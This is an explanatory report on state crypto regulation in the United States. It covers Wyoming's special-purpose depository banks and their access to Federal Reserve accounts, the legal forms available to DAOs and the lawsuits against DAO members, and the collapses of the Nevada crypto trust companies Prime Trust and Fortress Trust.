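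Neither side could rely on a law that mentions master accounts, which Reserve Banks have issued only since 1998. History doesn't settle the matter either. Tymkovich knew of no Reserve Bank refusing an account before 2015, and he took this as evidence that the Federal Reserve can manage risky banks without denying them accounts. But until recently, few applicants lacked both federal deposit insurance and a federal supervisor, so Reserve Banks had little reason to refuse anyone.

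Under Tymkovich's reading, states could compete by offering charters with a guaranteed connection to the payment system, much as *Marquette* guaranteed South Dakota's banks the right to charge their home state's interest rates. The state with the weakest charter would then decide who could connect. Under the majority's reading, the Reserve Banks have what Tymkovich called a "veto over states' chartering power". He thought they could manage the risk from weak charters in other ways, such as refusing risky deposits or holding nonmember banks to members' requirements. That would be harder with a new kind of bank whose only regular supervisor is a small state agency.

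### Kraken's one-year account

On March 4, 2026, the Kansas City Fed (2026) announced that it had approved a "limited purpose account" for Kraken Financial. It had earlier refused Custodia, another Tier 3 bank with the same Wyoming charter, under the same guidelines. At first it would not disclose the terms of Kraken's account, citing the confidentiality of applicants' business information. On March 26, House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026) sent a letter about the approval to the Reserve Bank's president, Jeff Schmid. The Kansas City Fed published the terms on May 8 in *Supplemental Information Regarding Kraken Financial Account* (2026).

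Kraken Financial's account at the Reserve Bank gives it access only to the Fedwire Funds Service, which banks use to send each other large, final payments. Kraken Financial may not borrow from the Reserve Bank, either for a few hours to cover a payment or through the discount window, the Federal Reserve's lending facility for banks. The Reserve Bank limits the account's end-of-day balance and pays no interest on it. No other company in Kraken Financial's parent group, including the Kraken exchange, may use the account.

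Because of these limits, a full-reserve bank can send payments from the account but can't sensibly keep its reserves there, so Kraken still has to hold most of its dollars in Treasuries or at other banks. It also lacks access to the automated clearinghouse, the network for routine payments such as salaries and bills. Ledger Insights reported that Kraken had argued payment accounts should include this access by default. But a bank can end up extending credit on that network, whereas the Federal Reserve can automatically reject a Fedwire payment that would overdraw an account. Kraken planned to introduce services in phases, beginning with institutional clients, according to PYMNTS's *Kraken Cracked the Fed's Vault. It Still Can't Spend*.

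The banking industry objected to Kraken's account. The Federal Reserve Board had asked for public comment on a possible limited payment account in December 2025, but had not yet made a formal proposal when Kraken received a very similar account. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, complained in a statement quoted by the Congressional Research Service that the approval "front-runs the Board's public comment process". Brooke Ybarra of the American Bankers Association told American Banker's *Kraken first crypto bank to get Fed master account* that the move "puts the cart so far ahead" that the horse would never catch up. Reuters' *Crypto giant Kraken's Fed payment account sparks concerns about risks* (2026) reported that the account, and others likely to follow, could create vulnerabilities in the financial system despite the restrictions.

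The Reserve Bank replied that it had decided a single request under existing law and had not created a new type of account. That is true, but it also wrote that the account "could be viewed as a pilot of the payment account concept", which is close to what the Bank Policy Institute was complaining about. The American Bankers Association was also in an awkward position, because it had argued in Custodia's case that Reserve Banks may grant or deny accounts as they judge best, and the Kansas City Reserve Bank had now used that discretion to grant one.

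Few other applicants have got as far as Kraken. The Congressional Research Service counted three approvals of Tier 3 applicants between December 2022 and May 2026, and none in Tier 2. About half of the Tier 3 applicants had withdrawn or been turned down, and some had been waiting for years. PYMNTS counted 53 applicants in total, including those whose tier the Federal Reserve had not yet determined, and named the other two approved applicants as Numisma Bank and a cooperative. There are 357 uninsured institutions with accounts, but most are foreign banks or state credit unions, which are much more familiar to Reserve Banks than crypto custodians are.

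It is unclear why Kraken succeeded where Custodia had failed. The account Kraken received carries little credit risk for the Reserve Bank, the two firms have different businesses, and federal policy toward crypto became much friendlier between January 2023 and March 2026. The Wyoming law probably explains little of the difference, because both banks had the same charter, though Kraken did need some kind of bank charter to be eligible.

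### Running a bank without the account

Custodia and Kraken both opened without a master account. The Reserve Bank told the appeals court that Custodia could instead work through a correspondent, a bank that has its own master account.

Tymkovich was skeptical. Custodia had to find a bank willing to accept it as a customer after the Federal Reserve had publicly turned it away, and that bank could change the terms or end the relationship at any time. The Reserve Banks also claim the right to end such an arrangement, and some services, including Fedwire, are open only to banks that settle in their own accounts. Depositors face a risk too, because the correspondent may lend out the cash it holds, which the SPDI itself may not do. Federal insurance normally covers only $250,000 of what one customer keeps at a bank, so if the SPDI in the earlier example put its $20 million of cash at a single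 correspondent, nearly all of it would be exposed to that bank's failure.

Custodia has nonetheless found a partner in Vantage Bank. Caitlin Long, Custodia's founder and chief executive, told the Wyoming committee in May 2025 that the two banks had launched Avits, which are tokenized deposits. Each token on a public blockchain represents a customer's dollars at a bank. DX Xpress, a Mexican logistics company, was using Avits, so they had at least one customer outside crypto, though the meeting records don't include volume. Custodia was still filing call reports in 2026, more than three years after the Federal Reserve rejected it. Tymkovich's comparison of being denied an account to "a death sentence" therefore overstates the harm in Custodia's case.

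A Federal Reserve account matters less for custody, since a custodian can move coins on a blockchain without one. Kraken Financial filed its first call report two years before it had an account. Its chief executive, Trevor Rutar, told the May 2025 committee that its client base and range of digital asset services had grown notably, and that several audits had confirmed its compliance. He was making these claims to the legislators who write the company's rules, but Kraken's experience suggests that the charter had some value as a license to hold other people's coins.

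N3XT designed its business so that many payments never leave the bank. Its founder, Scott Shay, also founded Signature Bank, which ran a payments network called Signet for crypto companies and other firms. Shay told The Block that Signet was "transferring a trillion dollars on the system" by the end of 2022 (*Ex-Signature Bank chair warns big banks could use blockchain*, 2026). Regulators seized Signature in March 2023 after customers withdrew more than $10 billion in a single day. At the time, the bank reported $110 billion in assets and $89 billion in deposits.

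N3XT's answer to that failure is the SPDI's full reserve. Its customers pay each other in dollars at any hour on a private blockchain, and no other bank has to clear the payments because they stay on N3XT's own ledger. Dollars still have to enter and leave through the ordinary banking system, and N3XT is not among the Tier 3 applicants that had received an account by May 2026. N3XT calls itself the first "narrow bank" in the United States, meaning a bank that holds only very safe assets against its deposits, but Custodia and Kraken opened earlier under the same reserve rule.

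Shay's account of Signet suggests that demand for payment networks like it goes beyond crypto. He told The Block that shipping and logistics made up about half of Signet's transactions by late 2022, though perhaps less than a tenth of the money, and he hopes N3XT will grow in those industries. In August 2026 Wyoming's regulators allowed N3XT's customers to use its digital token with foreign counterparties, according to PYMNTS's *N3XT Unveils Tokenized Cross-Border Payments*.

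N3XT's chief compliance officer, Amanda Ortego, was previously Wyoming's deputy banking commissioner and chief bank examiner. She presumably knows the rules better than almost anyone, which is good for compliance. But it must be hard for a small agency to examine a bank whose compliance chief used to be its own chief examiner, and its examiners may come to see SPDIs as future employers.

The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 53, Senate* (2026) also lets an SPDI convert into an ordinary state bank. A converted SPDI could lend, and it would move from Tier 3 to Tier 1 because ordinary state banks must have federal deposit insurance. But a federal insurer would have to agree to cover it, which the 2019 law was meant to make unnecessary.

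In May 2026, Kraken's parent company announced that it had applied to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency for a national trust charter, which it described as a complement to the Wyoming charter. Orrick's *Kansas City Fed releases details on first Fed account* (2026) reports the company's explanation that some institutional clients need a federally regulated custodian.

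## Who used the legal forms for decentralized organizations?

A DAO needs less from a state than a crypto bank does, because it doesn't need an account at the Federal Reserve. It mainly needs courts to treat it as separate from the people who vote in it, so that those people don't owe its debts. Wyoming began offering that protection in 2021, and a few hundred organizations registered in the first year or so. The best-known DAOs stayed away until 2024, when the state passed a second law based on a different model.

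### The risk of having no legal form

Courts may treat a DAO without a legal form as a partnership, because people who co-own and run a business for profit are usually general partners under American law, even if they didn't intend to be. The law firm Kramer Levin, which studied DAO registrations in 2022, warned that token holders in the United States could in theory be liable for all of a DAO's debts, even if most of the tokens were held abroad. A claimant would first have to identify the holders, which is hard when the blockchain shows only pseudonymous addresses.

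In September 2022, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal commodities regulator, sued a DAO over software for leveraged bets on crypto prices. A company called bZeroX had offered the software without registering with the CFTC. In 2021 the company's two founders handed control of the software to the DAO, later named Ooki DAO. One of them had told users that regulators could then demand nothing of the founders, because the community would own everything. The CFTC settled with the company and the founders for $250,000. In its case against the DAO, it counted anyone who had voted with Ooki tokens as a member. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented because she saw no basis in the law for this definition and thought it would discourage people from taking part in governance.

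Ooki DAO never appeared in court, though several crypto groups filed briefs. The CFTC delivered its complaint through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. In December 2022, the federal court in San Francisco accepted this as valid service and held that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association under California law. In June 2023 it entered a default judgment with a penalty of $643,542, a permanent trading ban and an order to take down the website. Jake Gray, in *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO With Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*, expected the result to matter well beyond Ooki. But the judgment was against the DAO alone, so the court did not have to decide which voters would pay.

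Customers of the same software sued the token holders directly. In November 2021 a thief used a phishing email to get a developer's keys and took about $55 million. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, customers who had lost about $1.7 million claimed that the DAO was negligent and that its token holders were partners. A federal judge in San Diego let the claim proceed in March 2023. The judge found that the complaint described a partnership because it alleged that token holders could vote on how to spend the treasury and could share in profits. The judge dismissed two companies from the case because the customers had not alleged that the companies held tokens.

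The defendants in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* included some of the largest investors in crypto. Lido lets owners of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, pool their coins to earn rewards for helping to validate transactions. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange, lost money and sued, claiming that the tokens were unregistered securities. In November 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco held that Samuels had plausibly alleged that Lido was a general partnership. The alleged partners included the investment firms Paradigm, Dragonfly and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which according to the complaint had helped to run Lido. The judge dismissed the claims against a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because the complaint did not allege that it had been active enough in Lido.

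An ordinary token holder can't tell from these cases what would make them liable. The CFTC relied on voting, the San Diego judge on holding tokens that carried votes, and the Lido judge on taking part in the business. The legal basis is also thin. The *Sarcuni* and *Lido* rulings tested only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. Bloomberg Government's *Sue Or Be Sued* (2025) noted that only federal courts in California had considered whether a DAO can sue or be sued, and that none had ruled on this in a case where the DAO itself appeared. Still, even a plausible claim of unlimited liability is a serious risk for an investment firm with billions of dollars to lose.

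### Three LLCs and a nonprofit

Vermont, Wyoming and Tennessee each adapted the LLC. Wyoming's later form, the DUNA, is a nonprofit association instead.

| | Vermont blockchain-based LLC, 2018 | Wyoming DAO LLC, 2021 | Tennessee decentralized organization, 2022 | Wyoming DUNA, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | One or more | One or more | One or more | At least 100 |
| Who owes its debts | The company | The company | The company | The association |
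| Profit | May go to members | May go to members | May go to members | Must serve a nonprofit purpose |
| Code in public filings | No identifier | Public identifier of the code | The same, with a definition of "identifier" | No identifier, and no filing needed to exist |

Vermont changed its LLC law the least. An LLC that elects to be blockchain-based must cover certain points in its operating agreement, such as whether its blockchain is public, how members vote on software changes and what happens after a security breach. Operating agreements are private, so nobody can find a DAO's code through the state's records. In 2019, dOrg, a collective of software developers, used the Vermont law to become one of the first DAOs with a legal form.

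Wyoming gave code legal force. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically, for example by counting votes and releasing money. Under the Wyoming Legislature's 2021 act, either the members or a smart contract can manage a DAO LLC. If the smart contract conflicts with the articles of organization, the smart contract prevails on almost everything, but not on the required notices or the identifier. A programming error could therefore override the members' written agreement.

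The act's default rules also give members little protection from one another. Members owe each other no fiduciary duties, only a duty of good faith and fair dealing, and they can't demand records that are already available on a public blockchain. A member who withdraws forfeits any stake unless the organization's rules provide otherwise. The articles of organization must include a notice that members' rights may differ materially from those in other LLCs.

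Other provisions fit poorly with how DAOs work. A DAO LLC must amend its articles whenever its smart contracts change, which can happen often. If it approves no proposal and takes no action for a year, it must dissolve. An LLC managed by an algorithm may form only if someone can modify the code. This is a sensible precaution against errors, but many crypto projects lock their code to show that nobody controls it.

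Tennessee largely copied Wyoming's language in April 2022 and added a definition of the public identifier, which Wyoming's legislators then used in a draft bill. According to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's minutes of a September 2022 committee meeting, the draft apparently accepted a published white paper as an identifier. The committee removed white papers, which describe a project without showing its code, before voting to sponsor the bill. Karen Wheeler, the deputy secretary of state, told the committee that her office had no recourse if a DAO LLC failed to update its identifier.

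### Hundreds of registrations, few known DAOs

Wyoming had 357 active DAO LLCs on September 15, 2022, less than fifteen months after its law took effect. In May 2025 it had 472, according to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office. Net of dissolutions, the total grew by about 25 a month up to September 2022 and by fewer than four a month after that. Tennessee had fewer than five registrations in July 2022, three months after its law passed. Wyoming also had more than Vermont in Kramer Levin's count that month.

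Kramer Levin put the number of active DAOs worldwide at nearly 5,000, with $9.7 billion in their treasuries and more than 600,000 active voters. If every Wyoming registration was a real DAO, the state had about 7 percent of them. The real share was probably lower, because one person can register a DAO LLC, and Kramer Levin found no way to tell how many of the registered companies were working DAOs. The identifier should have let anyone look up a company's code and see whether people were voting through it, but Wheeler's office could not make companies keep the identifier current.

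Some DAOs did register as Wyoming DAO LLCs. CityDAO, whose members wanted to govern land through token votes, set one up in 2021 and bought 40 acres near Cody. But Kramer Levin found that none of the best-known DAOs had registered in Wyoming by July 2022. Most DAOs had no legal form. Some token holders participated through their own companies, and some DAOs used ordinary LLCs or Cayman Islands foundations.

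Securities law gave the larger DAOs a strong reason to avoid the Wyoming form. An investment usually counts as a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Many DAOs argued that their tokens were only voting tools, and making token holders owners of a company that could pay them profits would have weakened that argument. The 2021 act defines a membership interest as an ownership share. It lets the DAO's documents label that interest a "digital security" or a "digital consumer asset", but the label doesn't bind the SEC.

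Taxes were a related problem. By default, the federal government taxes an LLC with several members as a partnership, so the LLC must report each member's share of income under that member's name, which a DAO with thousands of pseudonymous holders can't do. A Cayman foundation company avoids much of this problem because it can exist without owners. It holds the treasury and signs contracts, and its directors can agree to follow the token votes.

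### The Corporate Transparency Act

In 2021, Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to tell the Treasury's financial crimes unit who controlled them or owned at least a quarter of them. It covered companies created by filing a document with a state, including every DAO LLC. Reporting began in 2024, and existing companies had until January 1, 2025 to report.

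This could be difficult for a DAO. If a smart contract runs the company, it is unclear who controls it, and a large holder may be known only by a blockchain address. Colin Crossman, who ran the business division in Wyoming's secretary of state's office, told legislators in May 2025 that dissolutions had risen at the end of 2024, probably because of uncertainty about the act, and that new registrations had recently increased again.

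The timing supports Crossman. On December 3, 2024, a federal court in Texas blocked the act nationwide (Wyoming Secretary of State, *Secretary Gray Celebrates Nationwide Injunction of CTA*, 2024). An appeals court restored it before Christmas and blocked it again within days (Sheridan Media, *SOS Gray Applauds Court Ruling to Block CTA*). An owner with no use for an inactive DAO LLC could escape the confusion by dissolving it. In March 2025 the Treasury suspended enforcement against US citizens and domestic companies (Wyoming Secretary of State, *Secretary Gray Celebrates Trump Administration's Suspension of CTA Reporting Requirement*, 2025).

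The reporting rule can't explain much of the form's early unpopularity, since the well-known DAOs had already stayed away in 2022. If Crossman is right, the dissolutions also suggest that many of these companies were doing little, because a DAO with a treasury and active members would have had more reason to file the report or wait for the courts.

### A form that a venture firm helped to shape

In 2021 Miles Jennings, a lawyer at a16z's crypto arm, and David Kerr of the consultancy Cowrie proposed that decentralized organizations instead become unincorporated nonprofit associations. Many states already had laws for these associations, written for groups such as clubs and neighborhood associations. Such a group can own property and go to court without incorporating, and its members are not personally liable for its debts. A nonprofit purpose also weakens the claim that members are partners,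 because partnership law covers businesses run for profit.

Wyoming's DUNA law, which took effect in July 2024, adapted this idea to DAOs. A DUNA may earn money but must use it for its nonprofit purpose, so it can't pay dividends. It may pay reasonable compensation for services, including taking part in votes, and may buy back memberships if its rules allow. It can keep its rules in smart contracts. Because it exists without any state filing, the Corporate Transparency Act's definition of a reporting company didn't cover it.

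Jennings told Fortune (2024) that the law would be a "boon" for the government because it would bring DAOs into the tax system. He added that a DUNA would not protect a DAO that broke the law, but it would let the DAO hire a lawyer and appear in court, which Ooki DAO never did, without making every voter liable. A DUNA has no directors, officers or mission to maximize profit, which should make its tokens look less like shares, though Jennings admitted that the SEC might still take an interest.

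a16z had its own reasons to want the law. It was a large holder of tokens in Uniswap, a crypto exchange that runs as software on blockchains, and a defendant in the Lido case when the governor signed the DUNA bill in March 2024. Its involvement doesn't make the law a bad one, because the small voter gets the same protection. But creditors and injured customers had no comparable sponsor, and the 100-member rule does nothing for them. If hackers empty a DUNA's treasury, its customers can't turn to the members as the customers in *Sarcuni* did.

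In 2024, Nouns became the first well-known DAO to adopt the form. It auctions one piece of digital art a day, and the buyers vote on how to spend the proceeds. Uniswap's token holders followed in September 2025 and named their association DUNI. They set aside about $16.5 million in tokens for legal costs and past taxes, because the nonprofit form does not by itself exempt an association from federal tax.

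Uniswap soon tested the limits of the nonprofit rule. In December 2025 its token holders voted to collect fees on trades and use them to destroy UNI, the exchange's own token, and to destroy another 100 million UNI from the treasury. Destroying tokens gives each remaining holder a larger share of the votes and usually supports the price, much as a company's share buyback does. Members receive no money, so this isn't a dividend, but a court might still ask whether the DAO was serving its nonprofit purpose or enriching its members, especially if an unpaid creditor raised the issue.

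The SEC has since become less of a threat. In the fall of 2026 its staff said that token holders who vote do not automatically control a network, which matters because securities law depends partly on whose efforts produce the profits. Daodu (2026) reported in *SEC Staff Says Token Holders Who Vote Don't Automatically Control a Network* that Uniswap's token barely moved on the news. The guidance doesn't settle who is liable. If a DAO has no legal form, a token holder with too little control to matter under securities law may still be a partner under state law.

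DUNAs don't have to register, so there is no official count. At a May 2025 meeting, Matthew Kaufman, who advised Wyoming's blockchain committee on the governor's behalf, reported strong interest in DUNAs but confusion about the 100-member threshold, the conversion of existing organizations and the rules on registered agents. The threshold is hard to apply to a group whose members are blockchain addresses, because one person can hold a hundred of them. Kerr asked for clearer definitions at the same meeting, and the committee requested a bill to amend the law.

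Alabama's DUNA law took effect in October 2026, too recently for its use to show much. The state also has to attract DAOs that can already form a DUNA in Wyoming without going there. Adoption by a second state may still make the form less strange to judges elsewhere. None of the California cases involved a DAO with a Wyoming legal form, so they don't show whether a California court would respect a DUNA's liability shield. California's own law protecting members of nonprofit associations may help.

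### American CryptoFed

The founders of American CryptoFed formed a DAO LLC as soon as Wyoming allowed it. In *Wyoming's American CryptoFed DAO Isn't Worried About SEC Enforcement Action*, Jean (2023) described American CryptoFed as the state's first legally recognized DAO. It planned two tokens, a stable token called Ducat and a governance token called Locke. In September 2021 it filed two forms with the SEC to register both tokens, and one of the forms was for a public offering.

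The SEC opened proceedings in November 2021 to block the first registration and in November 2022 to stop the offering. It alleged that the offering document contained materially misleading statements and omissions, according to Goodwin's *Digital Currency & Blockchain Briefing* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *In DAO v. Bureaucratic Formalities, Bureaucracy Wins* argued that CryptoFed, acting without a lawyer, had tried to register its tokens as securities while deliberately leaving out financial statements and filing a legal opinion that the tokens weren't really securities. If CryptoFed believed that, it could have asked the SEC for an exemption and sued if the agency refused.

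CryptoFed tried to withdraw both filings in the summer of 2022, but the SEC would not let it. Even the agency's enforcement staff asked to drop the first case because there was nothing left to decide. The commissioners refused in June 2023, with two dissenting. Xiaomeng Zhou, CryptoFed's chief financial officer, had told Jean that March that the company would "overcome the SEC issues sooner or later".

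That took until February 2, 2026, by which time federal policy on crypto had changed. In the SEC's *Order Dismissing Proceedings* (2026), the commissioners accepted that CryptoFed had validly withdrawn the first filing in July 2022, since no statute, rule or staff guidance had prevented the withdrawal. They also allowed CryptoFed to withdraw the second filing. CryptoFed had spent more than three years defending filings it no longer wanted to use. The commissioners took no position on whether Ducat and Locke are securities.

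Wyoming's secretary of state registers DAOs and also enforces the state's securities law. On March 6, 2026, at the office's request, a state district judge barred CryptoFed from issuing its Locke token without first registering it as a security. "Wyoming's securities laws must mean something," said Chuck Gray, the secretary of state (Wyoming Secretary of State, *Secretary of State Applauds Wyoming District Court's Decision Granting Summary Judgment*, 2026). The office did accept some tokens. By September 2022 it had 51 utility tokens on its register, which are tokens people buy to use rather than as an investment.

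CryptoFed's founders think the state has offered them a legal form they can't use. In 2023 they told legislators that a DAO can't begin to operate without issuing tokens, which may break the securities laws. They asked for a rule that giving out tokens is not a sale of securities if the recipients pay no money or other definite consideration. Moeller and Zhou (2024) also argued that the state had to define the offense more clearly, citing *Kolender v. Lawson*, in which the US Supreme Court struck down a loitering law as too vague.

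American CryptoFed DAO's founders rely mainly on a 2023 ruling on the crypto company Ripple. A federal judge in New York held that Ripple had not sold securities when it gave its XRP tokens to employees as pay and to other companies for their work, because the recipients had paid Ripple nothing. The DAO's *Regulatory Clarity for Intrastate Token Issuance by Wyoming DAOs and DUNAs* (2026) adds an argument from Wyoming's property code, which treats virtual currency as money. The founders read the code's categories as mutually exclusive, so that a virtual currency can't also be a digital security.

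The state's lawyers called the Ripple decision an outlier, and they have a point. Courts have long accepted that people can invest by contributing goods or services instead of cash, and someone who works for a token has given something up for it. The property code helps CryptoFed only if Locke is a virtual currency, yet CryptoFed described Locke to the SEC as a governance token. CryptoFed's complaint about the DAO law is stronger, because the legislature invited organizations that run on tokens without settling when those organizations could issue tokens. Still, the 2021 act never promised an exemption and expressly allowed for memberships that are securities.

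CryptoFed appealed to the Wyoming Supreme Court. In its brief, summarized in American CryptoFed DAO's *Due Process Violations by the Wyoming Secretary of State's Office* (2026), CryptoFed argues that the office abused its discretion, gave no fair notice and violated the state's administrative procedure law. It also invokes estoppel, which can stop an agency from going back on conduct that others relied on, and laches, which bars claims that come too late. The court scheduled oral argument for September 9, 2026, according to its *Order Setting Cases for Oral Argument* (2026). CryptoFed says it is converting to a DUNA, which would give its members a better-regarded form but would not settle whether Locke is a security.

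## What happened when state-supervised crypto firms failed?

Two Nevada trust companies that held crypto for customers have collapsed since 2023, each short of nearly all the cash it owed. Two state-chartered banks with large crypto businesses, Silvergate in California and Signature in New York, closed in March 2023, and their depositors got all their money back. They were repaid because Silvergate had enough assets and the federal government covered Signature's depositors, not because the banks had better state examiners.

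A state trust company is a firm that a state charters to hold assets for others. Like a Wyoming SPDI, it usually has neither federal deposit insurance nor a federal banking supervisor. Nevada did not impose a rule similar to the SPDI's full-reserve requirement on its trust companies. A trust company has little need for such a rule if it keeps customers' assets separate from its own, but neither Nevada firm could show that it still had everything its customers had handed over.

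### Prime Trust

Prime Trust, founded in 2016, held dollars and crypto for about 140 businesses and their customers. Its clients included FTX, Binance.US and Celsius (Fortune, 2023). At its peak it held more than $3.8 billion, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's July 2025 opinion in *In re Prime Core Technologies Inc*, which also describes how the firm failed.

In 2018 Prime set up several offline wallets. It began moving its crypto to a commercial security platform in 2019, and by early 2020 it believed it had finished. In January 2021 it mistakenly gave some customers deposit addresses for one of the old wallets, and they sent crypto there. That December a customer asked to withdraw more ether than Prime had on the new platform. Employees traced the missing ether to the old wallet and discovered that Prime could no longer access it. Prime then used other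 customers' dollars to buy replacement ether.

Prime stayed open for eighteen months after its own staff found the gap. It fired its chief executive in November 2022 and laid off a third of its staff the following January, The Nevada Independent reported. By then, Nevada's regulator was monitoring the firm's solvency because a buyer might take it over, according to *Nevada Financial Institutions Division Statement Regarding Prime Trust LLC* (Williams, 2023). On June 21, 2023, the regulator ordered Prime to stop accepting customers' assets, and five days later it asked a state court to appoint a receiver, with Prime's consent.

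Prime Trust owed customers $85.6 million in cash but had $2.9 million, according to Protos' *Scott Purcell-linked Fortress Trust fails like Prime Trust before it*. It still had almost all of the crypto it owed because it had used other customers' cash to replace the ether in a lost wallet. As a result, customers who had never owned ether could lose dollars.

### Whose coins were they?

Prime filed for federal bankruptcy in August 2023. Its customers then had to argue over whether the assets in their accounts still belonged to them. If they did, customers could take them back; otherwise, the assets belonged to the bankruptcy estate, and customers would share them with everyone else Prime owed.

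The administrator winding up Prime relied on James Brennan, a forensic accountant, who testified that Prime had pooled customers' dollars with its own, moved money between bank accounts in round sums and apparently paid its operating costs from accounts funded mostly by customers. Prime also swept crypto from each customer's deposit address into shared wallets. It didn't regularly compare its ledger with the assets it held, and Brennan said someone had fraudulently manipulated the ledger.

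Coinbits, a bitcoin company, was trying to get its coins back. David Birnbaum, an executive there, argued that anyone could trace them because every bitcoin transaction is public. He was right that the transactions are public, but they can't settle who owns what is left in a pool after thousands of deposits and withdrawals. If ten people each put one coin in a shared wallet and the company spends four, the record shows where the four went but not whose they were. The judge ruled that even if Prime had held the assets in trust, it had mixed them "hopelessly", so they belonged to the estate.

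The customers' contracts did not help them much. Prime's standard agreement with businesses disclaimed any fiduciary relationship, and most businesses had also signed a custody agreement that let Prime invest and move their cash as it saw fit. The bankruptcy plan fixed each customer's claim at the dollar value of their crypto on the day Prime filed, so the claims do not grow when prices rise.

Under Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of commercial laws that nearly every state has adopted, assets in a securities account do not belong to the firm holding them. Parties can agree to treat other property, including crypto, the same way. It is still an open legal question whether such an agreement protects customers from other creditors' claims when the firm fails. Strike, a bitcoin payments company, had an agreement of this kind with Prime. In March 2026, a trust that pursues claims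 for Prime's creditors sued Strike for at least $13.9 million and 1,758 bitcoin, arguing that Strike had received them unfairly ahead of other creditors. Strike says it was only getting back its own property.

The 2025 ruling did not address Article 8, as SIFMA's *Motion of Amici Curiae for Leave to File a Brief* (2026) points out. SIFMA, the trade association for brokers and investment banks, joined two other industry groups in supporting Strike. Their members hold assets under the same clause and would suffer if it failed, which gives the groups an interest in the outcome but is also a reason to take their warning seriously. A win for Strike would protect customers against a custodian's other creditors, but it would not replace missing coins, because customers share any shortage under Article 8.

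Recovery has been slow. By October 2025 the administrator had raised about $35 million by selling Prime's crypto (Archer, 2025, *Prime Core Ch. 11 Admin Says It Cashed Out Crypto For $35M*). A year later the estate won a $9 million default judgment against the exchange Poloniex, which had not answered its suit (Tomlin, 2026, *Prime Trust wins $9M judgment against Justin Sun-owned Poloniex*). Businesses that withdrew their money in time may therefore have to return some of it.

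### Fortress Trust

Nevada licensed Fortress Trust on May 12, 2022. In September 2023, hackers stole $12 million to $15 million of crypto from Fortress's customers, though the firm first said that no funds had been lost. Ripple, which had agreed to buy Fortress, covered the loss and then abandoned the purchase. Ripple left its money in the firm for the time being, an arrangement that *Fortress CEO Scott Purcell steps down* (Weiss and Schwartz, 2023) describes as essentially a loan.

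Nevada's examiners began examining Fortress on September 25, 2023, and had not finished when it collapsed two years later. According to the Nevada Financial Institutions Division's *Petition for Appointment of Receiver, Temporary Injunction, and Other Permanent Relief* (2025), the examiners found in the meantime that Fortress was failing to reconcile customers' accounts, which means checking what it owed each customer against what it held. They barred Fortress from taking new clients and made it report every month.

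Starting in November 2024, Fortress reported that it had reconciled substantially all of its accounts and met the state's capital requirement. In March 2025 the regulator let it take new clients again. Fortress then failed to send financial statements for July, August and September. On October 7 it told the regulator that it was insolvent or close to it. It later told the regulator that it believed its earlier reports had contained false or misleading information.

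By then Fortress owed clients $8.37 million in cash but had $194,421. It also owed them $3.9 million in crypto but had $1.1 million, which brought the total shortfall to about $11 million. By late October its board had one director, though the law required five. The state ordered Fortress to stop taking customers' assets on October 22, and in November a court appointed John Guedry, who had taken over Prime in 2023, as receiver.

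Austin Campbell, a newsletter writer quoted by DL News, asked where the regulator was. It had been examining Fortress for two years. Its examiners identified the right problem within months and imposed a sensible restriction, then lifted it, relying on the firm's own reports. The petition mentions no independent check of the wallets or bank balances before March 2025. Asking each bank for a balance would have taken little effort, but the regulator also needed to know how much Fortress owed.

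Other states had some warning too. Fortress held money transmitter licenses in fifteen states. In 2024 the Connecticut Department of Banking alleged that Fortress lacked the net worth it requires of licensees and had not given proper notice of a change in control. Nevada measures capital differently, so Fortress could in principle have failed Connecticut's test and passed Nevada's. Still, Connecticut had publicly questioned the firm's finances before Nevada relaxed its limits on the firm.

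After the collapse, the other states could do little except withdraw their own permission. Georgia's *Final Order of Revocation of Money Transmitter License* (Georgia Department of Banking and Finance, 2025) revoked Fortress's license in November 2025. The department (2025) told residents they could claim against a surety bond, a guarantee that money transmitters buy to cover unpaid customers. These bonds are limited in amount and cover only customers of the licensed activity in that state.

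### Did the two firms share a founder?

News reports have linked both Prime Trust and Fortress to Scott Purcell, who founded Prime and was its chief executive. Purcell told Protos in October 2025 that he had never been a founder, employee, executive or board member of Fortress. He also said he had left as Prime's chief executive in December 2020, and he blamed others for its failure.

Earlier reports suggest otherwise. Crowdfund Insider's *Scott Purcell's New Startup Fortress Trust Hires More Former Regulators* called Purcell the founder and chief executive of Fortress Trust's parent company. Architect Partners (2023), a mergers adviser, listed Purcell and Anthony Botticella as the founders. Purcell discussed the theft as head of the company in an interview with Weiss (2023), *Fortress CEO says hackers stole up to $15 million, mostly in Bitcoin*. A month later, Purcell confirmed to Weiss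 and Schwartz that he was leaving and said he would stay on the parent company's board.

Purcell may be distinguishing the licensed trust company from its parent, but some of his earlier statements don't fit that distinction. The evidence for an overlap is strong, though it comes from the press and a deal adviser rather than from Nevada's petition or order. That evidence doesn't show that Purcell caused either failure. Prime gave out the wrong wallet addresses in January 2021, after the date he gives for leaving as chief executive. However, it had set up the wallet and organized the move to the new platform while he was in charge.

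Botticella became Fortress's chief executive in December 2023. In a declaration accompanying the Nevada Financial Institutions Division's *Order to Cease and Desist from Violations of NRS 669* (2025), he attributed the firm's difficulties to events before he took that job. He had previously been its chief trust and operations officer, and Fortress sent the state the faulty monthly reports after he became chief executive. The petition does not name who prepared them.

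When Nevada licensed Fortress, Prime had been having trouble with the old wallet for five months, but this was not public. If the state had known, it could have asked harder questions about Fortress, a new custodian with some of the same people as Prime.

### Silvergate and Signature

Silvergate was a small California bank that began seeking crypto firms as customers in 2013 and let them pay each other at any hour through its own network. It had joined the Federal Reserve System, so California and the Fed supervised it together. By September 2022, crypto customers had $11.9 billion on deposit there. After the exchange FTX collapsed that November, they withdrew about two-thirds of that money by the end of the year.

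Silvergate had put much of this money into bonds that had lost value as interest rates rose. It sold $5.2 billion of securities at a loss of more than $700 million and borrowed heavily from a Federal Home Loan Bank, one of the government-sponsored banks that lend to other banks. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it would close, and it repaid every depositor.

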